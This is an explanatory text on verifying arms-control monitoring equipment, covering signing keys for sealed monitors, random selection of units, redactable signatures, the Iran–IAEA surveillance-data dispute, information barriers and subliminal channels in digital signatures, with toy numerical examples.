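Even if the private key stays safe, the host can attack the way the inspector learns the public key. Coram, Hymel and colleagues explain in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (2014) how Sandia dealt with this in four generations of its item monitor, a battery-powered seal for containers of nuclear material. A loop of optical fibre holds the container shut, and the monitor sends a message if the loop opens. The monitor signs and encrypts its messages, because Coram and colleagues assume that the plant's operator does not see the data.

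| Generation | Signing key | Encryption key | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Shared secret, loaded by hand | A thief can steal the keys outside the monitor and forge messages |
| 2 | Private key made inside the monitor | As in generation 1 | The host can substitute its own public key if it also obtains the encryption key |
| 3 | As in generation 2, with a signing authority to vouch for the public key | As in generation 1 | Inspectors must still load and guard an encryption key for each monitor |
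| 4 | As in generation 3 | Negotiated by the monitor and the inspector's computer | The signing authority's private key needs close protection |

The first generation used shared keys to save battery power. Its simpler electronics were also easier to inspect for hidden features. In every generation, a monitor that detects tampering destroys its keys and switches to a default key. The inspector can recognise messages made with the default key as a sign of tampering, whereas silence could also mean a flat battery.

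The earlier seismic record shows the second generation's weakness most clearly. Its hash is 6 with the true first motion of +18 and 3 when that value is altered to −18.

1. The station makes its key pair and sends its public key, the exponent 3 and the number 33, over the host's network.
2. The host intercepts it and sends the inspector a public key of its own, the exponent 3 and the number 51. The host knows the matching private exponent, 11.
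3. The station signs the true record and sends it with the signature 30.
4. The host intercepts the record and changes +18 to −18. It raises the new hash, 3, to the eleventh power, divides by 51 and attaches the remainder, 24, as the signature.
5. The inspector cubes 24, divides by 51 and gets a remainder of 3, which matches the altered record.

The inspector's check was correct but used the wrong public key, so the host didn't need to break an algorithm or steal a private key. In the second-generation monitor, encryption makes this attack much harder because the host would also need the encryption key. A station that sends everything in readable form lacks that protection, so the delivery of its public key needs particular care.

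Collecting each monitor's public key in person becomes laborious with hundreds of monitors, so the third generation uses a *signing authority*, a device that the inspector controls. When the inspector sets up a monitor in a secure place, the monitor gives its public key to the authority, which signs it. The monitor later sends the key and the authority's signature together. The inspector therefore needs a trusted copy of only the authority's public key.

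Suppose the authority's private exponent is 27 and its public key is the exponent 3 and the number 55. It signs the station's number, 33, by raising it to the 27th power, dividing by 55 and keeping the remainder, 22. The inspector cubes 22, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 33. If the host substitutes 51 for the station's number, the signature still gives 33 and the inspector sees the mismatch. The monitor can use the same method to check that commands come from the inspector.

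In the fourth generation, the monitor and the inspector's computer each make half of the encryption key. They exchange the halves using temporary key pairs and then discard those pairs, so someone who recorded the traffic and later extracted the monitor's permanent private key still couldn't read the old messages. They can also replace the encryption key at any time, which lets the inspector give the operator an old key without revealing current data. These features add little for a station whose data are readable anyway.

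### What else the device might do

The host worries that the case protecting the key could also conceal a second instrument or a hidden switch, and the inspector has a similar worry about equipment the host supplies. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, points out that both sides are trying to establish that the equipment does what they agreed and nothing else.

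Brotz proposes checking each stage of development against the one before. The two sides first agree on a complete list of functions. They then compare the circuit diagram with that list, the board layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. Some comparisons can be exact. The software in a device fails if it differs from a trusted copy by one bit. But deciding whether a circuit diagram contains only the agreed functions takes judgement and leaves some doubt. In many cases the necessary tools do not exist yet. Brotz suggests testing such tools by planting changes in designs and counting how many the tools catch.

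A private key is an exception to this openness. In slides on their procedure for checking equipment, MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" among the design rules for both sides. A signing device necessarily breaks that rule, but it can keep the key secret from both sides. *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) describes a seal for warhead containers that generates its key pair in hardware when the host and the inspector switch it on together. The inspector reads out the public key immediately so that they can detect a later substitution. After that, the seal responds to only two commands, both requests for its stored messages.

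The host still has to make sure that the key is random. If the inspector supplied the key generator and can predict its output, the inspector can work out the key without opening the case. The host can't detect this from the public key, so it has to examine the generator. This is harder if a third party makes the key, as the manufacturer of an AI chip might.

### Choosing among identical units

A thorough examination can destroy the unit, which is one reason the Los Alamos procedure from the first section has the inspector choose at random among several copies that the host has certified. MacArthur and colleagues add safeguards before and after that choice. The two sides first design the equipment together, and neither may include a part that the other does not fully understand. After the choice, the spare copies go into storage under both sides' seals. The inspector takes apart the copy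 it takes home and compares it with the design, and both sides test the copy chosen for use on site before they use it.

For equipment that the inspector builds, such as the borehole station, the roles could be reversed, with the host choosing a copy to dismantle.

How well this works depends on the number of copies. Suppose the host supplies ten copies and secretly alters some of them, and that dismantling an altered copy always exposes the change. The host succeeds if an altered copy goes into use and every copy the inspector dismantles is unaltered.

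| Altered units out of ten | Host succeeds, one dismantled | Host caught, one dismantled | Host succeeds, three dismantled | Host caught, three dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the inspector dismantles only one unit, the host's best chance of success is 28 per cent. Dismantling three cuts that to 13 per cent, and a host that takes that chance has a 53 per cent risk of being caught. Random selection therefore deters tampering, but it can't prove that the unit in use is clean. It also doesn't protect against an alteration that dismantling would miss, or against a flaw in the shared design.

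Random selection gives the inspector more time and a better place to work. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues stress in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that somebody still has to examine the equipment, but can do so in the inspector's own laboratory. However, the inspector has to be sure that nobody has changed either unit since the selection, which is difficult for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. Modular equipment makes this easier because the inspector can take home a single part, such as one slab of a six-slab neutron detector, though very small parts are easier to lose track of.

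A host can use a magician's tricks to interfere with the inspectors' selection of units. *Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, draws on a workshop with an organisational psychologist and on research into stage magic. People often fail to notice a swap when they are distracted, and the paper's list of distractions includes fire alarms, medical emergencies and birthday cakes. A host can also steer the choice, for instance by putting the inspectors under time pressure and giving some units longer power cords, which make them easier to set up. The paper suggests that inspectors choose as a group or use dice, seal the chosen units at once, and pick both units before deciding which one to use and which to dismantle.

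The selection also has to come before the signing devices generate their keys, because the devices are no longer identical after that. Hauck and colleagues assume that equipment that has recorded classified information can never leave the host country, so the inspector can only examine a substitute. A seismic station's data are readable, so its only secret is its private key, which it erases when someone opens the case. When the station is retired, the two sides can therefore take apart the actual unit that produced the records, although a hidden program could have deleted itself by then.

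## How the host checks a record before it leaves

Even after dismantling a sample unit, the host can't be certain how the working device will behave. It can reduce that doubt by examining everything the device sends. For this release check, the host puts its own computer between the signing device and the transmitter. At the seismic station, the computer takes five steps:

1. It holds the new record in a buffer.
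2. It verifies the signature with the station's public key.
3. It reads each field and confirms that the record follows the agreed format.
4. It compares the measurements with those from the host's own seismometer nearby.
5. It sends the record unchanged at the agreed time, or withholds it and logs the reason.

The second step detects a device that puts other data where the signature belongs. It also lets the host find a faulty device before the inspector can accuse the host of tampering, but it cannot detect a message hidden in the choice of a valid signature. The fourth step detects a package that sends readings from a concealed second instrument, because those readings wouldn't follow the motion of the ground. A computer can do all of this in well under a second, so people are needed only when a record fails.

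### A format with nothing left to choose

Anything the device can vary without changing the measurement can carry a message. Suppose the format sets aside four bytes for the station number, but one byte is enough for all the stations in the treaty. If the host ignores the other three, the device can use them to send about 259 kilobytes of other data a day at one record a second. The format should drop those bytes or fix them at zero.

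The way a number is written can also carry hidden data. The texts 18, +18, 018 and 18.0 all represent the same number, so a device that can use any of them can send two hidden bits with each reading. The agreed format must therefore allow only one way to write each record. The host can enforce this without knowing what tricks to look for. Its computer reads the values from the record, writes a new record from them under the agreed rules, and compares the two byte by byte.

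The host can predict the message number and the time exactly, as long as the time is in whole seconds. If the record gave the time to the microsecond, the host could not confirm the last digits with its own clock, and the device could use them to hide up to 20 bits of information in each record.

The device could also send a message through its timing. If it delays a record by a hundredth of a second to mean 1 and sends it promptly to mean 0, it can send about 11 kilobytes a day. The buffer prevents this because the host sends every record a fixed time after the measurement, say five seconds, no matter when the device produced it. Every record should also have the same length, and the station should send one every second even when the ground is still. Otherwise the device could signal by reporting tremors that never happened. Fixed times also let the inspector treat any late record as a breach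 of the rules.

### Digits too small to check

The measurements themselves are harder to check. The station described earlier takes 120 readings a second, and the last binary digit of each is mostly noise. A rigged device can replace that digit with one bit of an encrypted message, which also looks random. It could send about 1.3 megabytes a day this way without changing any reading by more than one unit. Comparing the readings with those from the host's own seismometer is little help, because each instrument's electronics add different noise. Even if neither has been tampered with and they sit side by side, their readings will match in the large digits but not in the last ones.

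The parties could have the device round its readings before signing them. Suppose each instrument's own noise has a standard deviation of 4 units. Rounding to steps of size Δ adds an error with a variance of about Δ²/12, so the total noise becomes:

√(16 + Δ²/12)

Rounding to steps of 4 units raises the noise by only 4 per cent and removes two binary digits from each reading that could have carried a message, but the last remaining digit is still unpredictable. With steps of 40 units, the host's instrument would agree with the inspector's on about nine readings in ten, which leaves much less room for a message. But the noise would be about three times as high, and the station might miss the small or muffled explosions it was put on the host's territory to detect. The parties can reasonably round away the digits that are useless to the inspector, but for the remaining digits the host has to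 rely on its examination of the device.

### Removing a field without breaking the signature

A genuine record can also contain information the host wants to keep secret. Suppose the station measures vibration of its case to detect tampering, and the reading also reveals heavy vehicles on a nearby military road. The host can't blank out that reading without invalidating the record's signature. The inspector would see a failed check and couldn't tell whether the host had hidden a secret or forged data. Withholding the whole record would avoid the failed check, but the inspector would lose the ground motion data too.

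A redactable signature lets the host remove a field and leave the rest verifiable. One way to build it is with a *hash tree*. The device adds a random number to each removable field, then hashes every field separately, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and signs that last hash.

In this toy version, the hash of a field is its remainder after division by 33. To combine two hashes, the device doubles the first, adds the second and again keeps the remainder.

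| Field | Value | Random number added | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, record number and second | 7 + 413 + 30 = 450 | none | 21 |
| First motion | 18 | none | 18 |
| Temperature | 12 | none | 12 |
| Case vibration | 25 | 10 | 2 |

The first two hashes combine to 27 and the last two to 26. Combining 27 and 26 gives 14, which the device signs with its private exponent, 7, to get 20.

To hide the vibration, the host deletes the 25 and the 10 and sends the hash, 2, in their place. The inspector computes the other three hashes, combines all four and gets 14. Cubing the signature, 20, and dividing by 33 gives a remainder of 14, which matches, so the record passes. The inspector knows that the host removed the vibration reading and that everything else is as the device signed it. If the host had also changed the first motion to −18, the final hash would have been 8 and the check would have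 failed.

The random number stops the inspector from recovering the reading by guesswork. Without it, the inspector could hash every possible reading until one matched, which takes at most 65,536 attempts for a 16-bit reading. In the toy example, a hash of 2 is consistent with every vibration from 0 to 32.

However, a random number is a free field, which the format is supposed to exclude. The host can solve this by loading a secret seed into the device before installation. The device computes each random number from the seed and the message number, and the host repeats the calculation to check it. Knowing the random numbers doesn't help the host forge a reading, because if the hash function is secure, the host still can't find a different reading that gives the same hash.

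A tree is also compact. If a record contains 1,024 readings, the host can remove a block of 256 that forms one branch and leave a single 32-byte hash in its place. The host can keep the removed readings and later show them to an inspector on site, who can hash them to confirm that they are the originals. The agreement has to list the fields that the host may remove. If the list included the first motion, the host could hide a test by removing it.

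### What a gap should trigger

The host can also send nothing. The inspector can use the clock and the message number to detect delays and gaps, but not to determine their cause, so the agreement needs rules for both.

The release check takes a few seconds. A much longer time limit would let the host see how clearly the station recorded a test explosion before deciding whether to suppress the record. A short limit prevents this, but it won't stop a host that plans an outage before the test.

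Because equipment fails, the agreement has to allow for some missing records. But 2 per cent of a year is more than seven days, which is long enough to hide a test. The parties should also limit the length of any single gap and look at neighbouring stations together. If three stations each fail independently 2 per cent of the time, all three will be down at once for only about four minutes a year. An hour in which all three are down therefore needs an explanation, even if each station is within its allowance. The inspector could choose the dates for planned maintenance.

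The station can also store a copy of every record inside its sealed case. A broken antenna then causes only a delay, because the host can send the stored records later and their signatures will still be valid. The agreement can require the host to fill every gap within, say, a week. If the host doesn't, the inspector should have the right to visit the station without first proving bad faith, since the missing records may be the only proof. The host needs its own copies in case the inspector falsely claims that a record never arrived.

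### Recordings kept in Iran

Iran and the IAEA tried an arrangement in which the host stored the data and would release them later. The IAEA had cameras and other instruments in Iran to verify the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and an Iranian law ended the deal's extra monitoring from 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the agency could continue its necessary monitoring for up to three months, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The equipment kept recording, but the data stayed in Iran under seal.

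Iran said it would hand over the footage if the United States lifted its sanctions and delete it otherwise, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Release therefore depended on the United States, which was not party to the arrangement. The Arms Control Association noted that the detailed terms were in an unpublished annex.

The arrangement soon became unclear. The IAEA's report of 7 September 2021, under the same title, describes an agreement on 24 May to store the data for another month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had not extended the arrangement but had decided to keep the data for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran did not say whether the arrangement continued, and the IAEA had only informal indications that its equipment was still recording. Equipment that doesn't regularly transmit data to IAEA headquarters needs servicing every three months, and that deadline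 passed in late August.

The most serious gap came from a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. After an incident there on 23 June 2021, Iran removed the four IAEA cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, one was in pieces, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the disappearance very strange, while an unnamed Iranian official said that sabotage had destroyed the storage device, according to Press TV (2021), an Iranian state broadcaster. The inspectors had no way to verify the official's account.

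On 12 September 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors service "the identified equipment" and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran, sealed by both sides. The IAEA reported on 26 September that inspectors had then got access everywhere they needed except the Karaj workshop. *Iran Fails to Fully Honour Agreement on Monitoring Equipment, IAEA Says* (Murphy, 2021) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that the agreement did not cover Karaj. A list of sites in the published text would have made that position harder to defend. Iran allowed new cameras at Karaj in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

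In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove all the equipment it had installed under the 2015 deal, including 27 cameras. The IAEA said in a report that month that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted far longer. The only later recordings came from cameras installed at workshops in Esfahan in May 2023, according to an IAEA report quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, and the IAEA could not see those either. By then, Iran's envoy had set a broader condition for access, the full restoration of the deal, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

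In its February 2023 report, the IAEA said it would have to compare the stored recordings with Iran's declarations to confirm that they were intact, complete and accurate. Even then, the recordings would contain no information about the period after June 2022. The IAEA would need to establish a new baseline, and could not rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges than inspectors had previously observed. In its September 2025 report, the IAEA concluded that it would not be possible to restore the lost knowledge.

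Keeping the recordings at the monitored sites also exposed them to attack. In 2022, the IAEA stored cameras and data from a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Esfahan at those sites. Israeli and US strikes in June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Esfahan. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran also worried about the confidentiality of IAEA information after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme.

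Iran withheld everything, not just selected pictures. The recordings were under IAEA seal, and the IAEA's newer cameras also keep their data confidential. A release check would therefore have made little difference, but signed hashes might have helped. Each camera could have sent IAEA headquarters a signed hash of its recordings every day without disclosing their content. The IAEA would have known which cameras were still working and could later have detected any change to the recordings. Iran could also have protected the recordings from bombs and sabotage by storing encrypted copies abroad and keeping the key. Neither measure could have forced Iran to release them.

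### When the measurement itself is secret

Redaction works only if the host can separate sensitive information from what the inspector needs. For a nuclear warhead, one measurement can contain both. The peaks in a gamma-ray spectrum can show that an object contains plutonium, but their strengths also give clues about its design. The host can't release the spectrum in readable form without exposing those clues, or remove it without leaving the inspector nothing to verify.

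Sometimes the parties can avoid the measurement. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) describes perimeter monitoring, in which inspectors look only at what enters and leaves a site. The United States and the Soviet Union used it at two missile production sites to verify their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But counting containers at a gate doesn't show whether one of them holds a real warhead.

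The parties can put the detector behind an information barrier, where a processor compares the measurement with the agreed threshold, releases only a "yes" or "no", and erases the measurement. The device can then sign the answer together with the item's number, the threshold and the time. The host has only one bit of measurement data to check before release. Every measurement must take the same length of time, so that the timing reveals nothing.

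Even yes-or-no answers can disclose a secret if the inspector can ask enough questions. Suppose an object contains between 0 and 10 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspector can ask whether the mass is above a threshold. If the inspector can change the threshold each time, every answer can halve the range, and ten answers narrow it to about 10 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold in advance.

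Repeated measurements can leak information even with a fixed threshold, because each has some random error. Let m be the true mass, T the threshold, s the standard deviation of the error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a "yes" is then:

Φ((m − T)/s)

If 84 out of 100 measurements of an object give a "yes", the inspector can infer that its mass is about one standard deviation above the threshold. The parties can prevent this by limiting the number of measurements per object and setting the threshold well below the expected mass, so that a genuine object almost always gives a "yes".

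With an information barrier, the record consists of a one-bit answer and a 512-bit elliptic-curve signature. If the device can choose among many valid signatures for the same answer, it could use that choice to leak the secret spectrum a few bits at a time, even if every answer the host checks is a correct "yes".

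## Hidden messages inside valid signatures

### Counting missiles without locating them

Simmons discovered this kind of leak in a system that also had to answer a single yes-or-no question. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, puts the number of missiles at 100. Giant trucks would move the missiles at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A sensor in each silo would report whether a missile was present, sign the answer and send it to Moscow through an American facility.

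In this plan the United States was the host, and the Soviet Union, as inspector, needed signatures that the Americans could not forge. A 2018 article on ScienceBlogs describes a sealed unit containing a cryptographic module built by the Soviet side. The American defence company TRW had developed the system with the NSA, and it had passed expert review before it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could put more into its signature than the agreed answer. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify the silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. The NSA accepted that this could work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

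Some of this history is doubtful. ScienceBlogs reports a reader's objection that SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty that supposedly set the limit of 100, did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile. He wrote his account about 20 years later, with illustrations based on notes he no longer understood, so it is unclear exactly how the original leak would have worked. The United States never carried out the plan, which Simmons attributes to its cost.

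### The prisoners' problem

Simmons presented the idea in 1983 as the *prisoners' problem*. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read everything, and he hopes to trick one of them with a forgery. The prisoners therefore authenticate their messages and hide the escape plan in the authentication.

The warden corresponds to the host, who carries and reads the messages and might like to forge them. The prisoners correspond to the signing device and the inspector. The inspector can give the device a code before it goes into the ground, just as the prisoners can agree on one before the warden locks them up. Simmons called the hidden connection a *subliminal channel*.

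A device can hide a message in its signature whenever a record has more than one valid signature. If there are two, the device can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and the host's check passes either way. With N valid signatures, the device can send up to log<sub>2</sub> N hidden bits.

The US Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) allows a great many, because the device picks a new secret number, k, for every signature. A toy version uses the primes 23 and 11 and the number 2. The private key is 7, and the public key is the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> is divided by 23, which is 13. For the seismic record with hash 6, the signature consists of two numbers:

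- r = (2<sup>k</sup> mod 23) mod 11
- s = (6 + 7r)/k mod 11

Dividing by k here means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by k.

| Secret number k | Signature (r, s) | Host's check with public key 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 6) | Passes |
| 5 | (9, 5) | Passes |
| 8 | (3, 2) | Passes |

Nine of the ten possible values of k give a valid signature. An inspector who knows the private key can recover the value the device used by computing k = (6 + 7r)/s mod 11. For the signature (9, 5), this is 69/5 mod 11, which equals 5, so the device has sent the number 5. In the original full-size DSA, k has 160 bits, and Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, notes that all 160 can carry a message. The device encrypts the message first so that k looks random.

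An inspector without the private key can still receive a few bits. The device tries one k after another until some agreed bits of r match the message. A ten-bit message takes about a thousand tries, according to *The Newton Channel* by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, and each further bit doubles that number. A chip that tests 10,000 values a second could send about 16 bits in the ten seconds between two records. It can search for k before it has the measurement, because r doesn't depend on the record.

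### What a station could send in a day

A station that signs every ten seconds produces 8,640 records a day. With 10 hidden bits in each signature, it can send 10.8 kilobytes a day, enough for about 1,800 words of English. With 160 bits, it can send 172.8 kilobytes, or about 30,000 words.

A rigged seismometer may be able to leak more through its measurements than through its signatures. It could send over a megabyte a day in the last digits of its measurements, which the host can't check either. Leaks through signatures matter most when the record itself has almost no room for a hidden message, as with a missile sensor or an information barrier.

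Having the device generate its own private key may not limit the leak, because the device can leak the key to the inspector. Schneier describes a rigged chip that divides its 160-bit private key into 16 blocks and hides a randomly chosen block in each signature, along with a 4-bit label. The inspector would need about 54 signatures on average to collect all 16 blocks, which takes nine minutes at one signature every ten seconds. The inspector could then read all 160 hidden bits in later signatures and forge records.

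Some signature schemes let the inspector read hidden messages without being able to forge signatures. In *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, Simmons constructed one in which the signer's private key consists of three primes. The inspector gets only one of them, which is enough to recover the hidden message but not to sign.

### Was the Digital Signature Algorithm designed to leak?

DSA descends from an earlier scheme by Taher ElGamal, in which Simmons had already found a subliminal channel. That channel had three drawbacks: the reader needed the private key, some messages could not be sent, and others took too much computation to recover. With the toy prime 23, for example, ElGamal's scheme allows only values of k that share no factor with 22, which rules out more than half of them.

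In 1993 Simmons reported that DSA removed all three drawbacks, though no single channel removed them all. The 160-bit channel can carry any message and is easy to read, but the reader needs the private key. Two smaller channels don't require the key, but one leaves nearly all the computing to the sender and the other leaves it to the reader. Simmons's abstract, reproduced on a mailing list by May (1993) in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, calls the removal of the drawbacks a "remarkable coincidence" and DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". Because the NSA had helped develop DSA, this suggested that somebody had designed it to leak. A senior NSA official denied that at the conference where Simmons presented the work.

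Anderson and colleagues later sided with the official, because they had found a bigger leak in ElGamal's scheme. With the toy prime 23, the scheme uses a number such as 5, whose powers run through all 22 nonzero remainders. Anyone can raise r = 5<sup>k</sup> mod 23 to the 11th power and take the remainder mod 23. The result is 1 if k is even and 22 if k is odd, so k carries one bit that everyone can read. This works because 22 has the small factor 2. With a real prime p, the number p − 1 can have many small factors, and each exposes more of k. If ElGamal's scheme used a prime given in the original DSA specification, anyone could read about 352 bits per signature without the private key.

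DSA avoids this by using only powers of a number that produces a prime number of different remainders, such as the 11 in the toy version. Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that its design minimises the hidden capacity. They add that a signer who uses the ElGamal leak gives up one bit of the private key for every hidden bit of capacity.

Simmons was right that DSA's remaining channel is unusually convenient, and Anderson and colleagues were right that DSA closes a larger one. Closing the larger channel is good evidence against the suspicion that DSA's designers wanted the greatest possible leak. But both sides compared DSA with ElGamal's scheme, and a host needs to compare it with a scheme that has no channel. By that standard, DSA was a poor choice for treaty monitoring, although Sandia used it in its 1992 module.

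### Exactly one valid signature

The simplest defence is a scheme in which every record has exactly one valid signature. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA without any random input. In the toy RSA example, the seismic record's signature was 30, the only number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33. The device therefore cannot hide a message by choosing among valid signatures.

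For this to hold, the host must reject signatures of 33 or more, since 63 would also pass. The two sides must also fix how the device turns the record into a hash, because one common form of RSA mixes in a random number at that step.

The third detail is the public key. Suppose the device's maker uses 77 instead of 33 and keeps the exponent 3. Then 19, 41 and 52 are all valid signatures for the hash 6, and the device can again choose among them. But there are only 77 possible signatures for 77 possible hashes, so if some hashes have three signatures, others must have none. In this case, more than half have none. The two sides can therefore test a new device by generating a few dozen random numbers together and having it sign them. A device with a bad key will almost certainly fail to sign some of them.

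Unique signatures require no extra communication, and the host can check them without help. Their main weakness is that a large quantum computer would break RSA.

### Why a promise to sign predictably isn't enough

EdDSA, a modern elliptic-curve scheme, is supposed to be deterministic too. The device computes its secret number by hashing the record together with the private key, so the same record should always get the same signature. But *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (Hartl 2018) explains that the host can't repeat that calculation without the private key. If the device inserts a message in place of the computed number, the signature is still valid. The common version of EdDSA can carry about 252 hidden bits per signature, or 272 kilobytes a day at the station's rate.

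The host could prove cheating if the device signed the same record twice and produced different signatures, but genuine monitoring records never repeat because each has a new number and time. The host could submit identical test records, but a rigged device could store and reuse its earlier signatures, or behave properly whenever it detects a test.

A device could also prove that it followed the rule without revealing its private key. Hartl describes a method for this by Bohli, Vasco and Steinwandt, but considers its proofs, at several megabytes each, far too large for ordinary network traffic. A cable between the device and the host's computer could carry one every ten seconds, but a small device might struggle to compute them in time. The host must also remove each proof before transmission, because it can contain a hidden message.

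To save work, the host could demand proofs for only a random sample of records. This would catch a device that hides something in every signature, but would probably miss one that needs to send only one message. If the host samples one record in a hundred, a sensor that reveals its silo once has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection.

Another option is to fix the secret numbers beforehand. The device calculates a long list of them, publishes the value of 2<sup>k</sup> (or its elliptic-curve equivalent) for each, and then has to use the secret numbers in order. At 32 bytes each, the station's list is about 101 megabytes a year. Hartl objects that the device can hide a message in the list while making it. That is a serious problem for a general-purpose computer but less so for a monitoring station, because a list completed before the device reaches the site can't contain information the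 device collects there.

The parties could also return to the 1972 idea of handing over keys after use. The device would change its key pair every day and release the old private key once the inspector had that day's records. The host could then recompute every signature and check whether the device had followed the rule. A cheating device could still leak information for up to a day before the host noticed. The host could also use the released key to forge that day's records, so the inspector would have to deposit a hash of the genuine ones with others before the key was released.

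### Randomness from the host

If the device needs a random number, the host can help choose it. The host can't choose the whole number, because anyone who knows k can calculate the private key from a signature. Schneier gives a protocol for DSA in which the two sides combine their choices:

1. The device picks a secret number, say 3, and sends the host u = 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.
2. The host picks a random number, say 8, and sends it to the device.
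3. The device multiplies the two and uses the remainder after division by 11 as its k. This is 24 mod 11, or 2, and the signature is (4, 6).
4. The host raises u to the power of its own number. The remainder of 8<sup>8</sup> after division by 23 is 4, which matches r, so the device used the agreed k.

The device might have been programmed to make k equal 5, but it had to commit to its 3 before it received the host's number. The host still can't calculate k, because with full-size numbers it can't work out the device's 3 from u.

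The host can now hide its own message in r, because it sees u before choosing its number and can try different numbers until r contains the message. Simmons called this the *Cuckoo's Channel*. It is a minor problem in a two-party treaty, since a host can usually send messages from its own territory anyway. Schneier mentions a longer version of the protocol that prevents it. One way to prevent the channel is for the host to send a hash of its number before it sees u.

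A greater danger to the inspector is that the host could learn the device's private key and forge records from then on. The host can do this if the device ever uses the same secret number twice with different numbers from the host, because that gives the host two equations with only two unknowns, the secret number and the private key. A host might try to cause this by cutting the power at the right moment, hoping that the device restarts from an old state. The device therefore has to record each secret number as used before it answers the host.

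### Desmedt's active warden

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) goes further by letting the host, which Desmedt calls an *active warden*, alter everything that passes between the device and the inspector. The inspector asks the device random questions that only the real device can answer, instead of receiving a signature. The host disguises the answers without making them invalid.

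In a toy version, the device's public key consists of the numbers 77 and 25. The device stores a secret number, 16, whose square leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. Suppose the record is a single 0, meaning the ground first moved up. All the multiplications below keep only the remainder after division by 77.

1. The device gives the record to the host, which passes it to the inspector.
2. The device picks a number, 3, and sends the host its square, 9.
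3. The host picks a random number, 10, whose square leaves 23. It multiplies 9 by 23 and sends the result, 53, to the inspector.
4. The inspector sends back a random 0 or 1. Suppose it sends 1.
5. The device multiplies its 3 by the secret 16 and sends the host 48. (If the question had been 0, it would have sent just the 3.)
6. The host checks that 48 squared equals 9 × 25. Both leave 71. It then multiplies 48 by its own 10 and sends the result, 18, to the inspector.
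7. The inspector checks that 18 squared equals 53 × 25. Both leave 16, so the answer is correct.

They repeat steps 2 to 7 until the inspector is satisfied. A host that doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one of the two questions, so it has a one in two chance of passing each round.

The device could have chosen 3 as a code word, but the inspector never sees the 3. If the device had picked 5 and the host 6, the inspector would have received the same 53 and 18. Every choice by the device is equally consistent with what the inspector sees, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power couldn't recover the code word.

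In the full protocol, the proof depends on the record's contents. Each bit of the record adds another squaring, and each 1 also adds a factor of four, so the answers for one record don't work for another. The device also varies plus and minus signs, which the toy version leaves out. In step 3, the host tests the Jacobi symbol of the device's number because the host's multiplication would not disguise this mathematical property. Before the device goes into service, it must prove to the host that its public number has the right form.

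The inspector's questions can carry hidden messages too, such as an order to a second instrument in the package. Desmedt solves this by having the host scramble each question. The host first commits to a random string of bits, and the inspector then sends its question. The host flips the bits of the question wherever the string has a 1, passes the result to the device, and shows the string to the inspector. If the inspector can break the commitment, it can read the string early and choose what reaches the device. The inspector can commit first instead, but then a host that breaks the commitment can impersonate the device. The parties have to decide which of them should bear the risk of a broken commitment.

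The main drawback of running the protocol is the time spent exchanging messages. With a single public number like 25, the inspector needs 64 rounds to reduce the chance of forgery to one in 2<sup>64</sup>. A satellite exchange takes half a second, so this would take about 32 seconds, too long for a station that reports every ten seconds. With eight public numbers, the inspector can ask eight questions at once and needs only eight rounds, which would take a little over four seconds. Desmedt estimates that the computing time could be similar to RSA's.

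A more serious drawback for a treaty is that the inspector has no lasting proof. It knows the record is genuine because it asked the questions itself, but anyone can invent matching questions and answers afterwards. Desmedt therefore also describes a version that produces real signatures. The device and the host jointly choose the random numbers in a scheme by Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, and the host checks each signature and randomises its sign before releasing it. That version is less practical, and the host must store a growing set of data about earlier signatures.

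The device can still send one bit by giving a wrong number in step 2 or 5. The host then has to stop the protocol, and the inspector sees that it stopped. Desmedt doesn't count this as subliminal because the host notices it. The inspector also can't be sure that the device caused the stop, since the host may have stopped the protocol itself or tried to pass off a forgery. If the device signs everything it sends to the host, the host can later prove that the device caused the failure.

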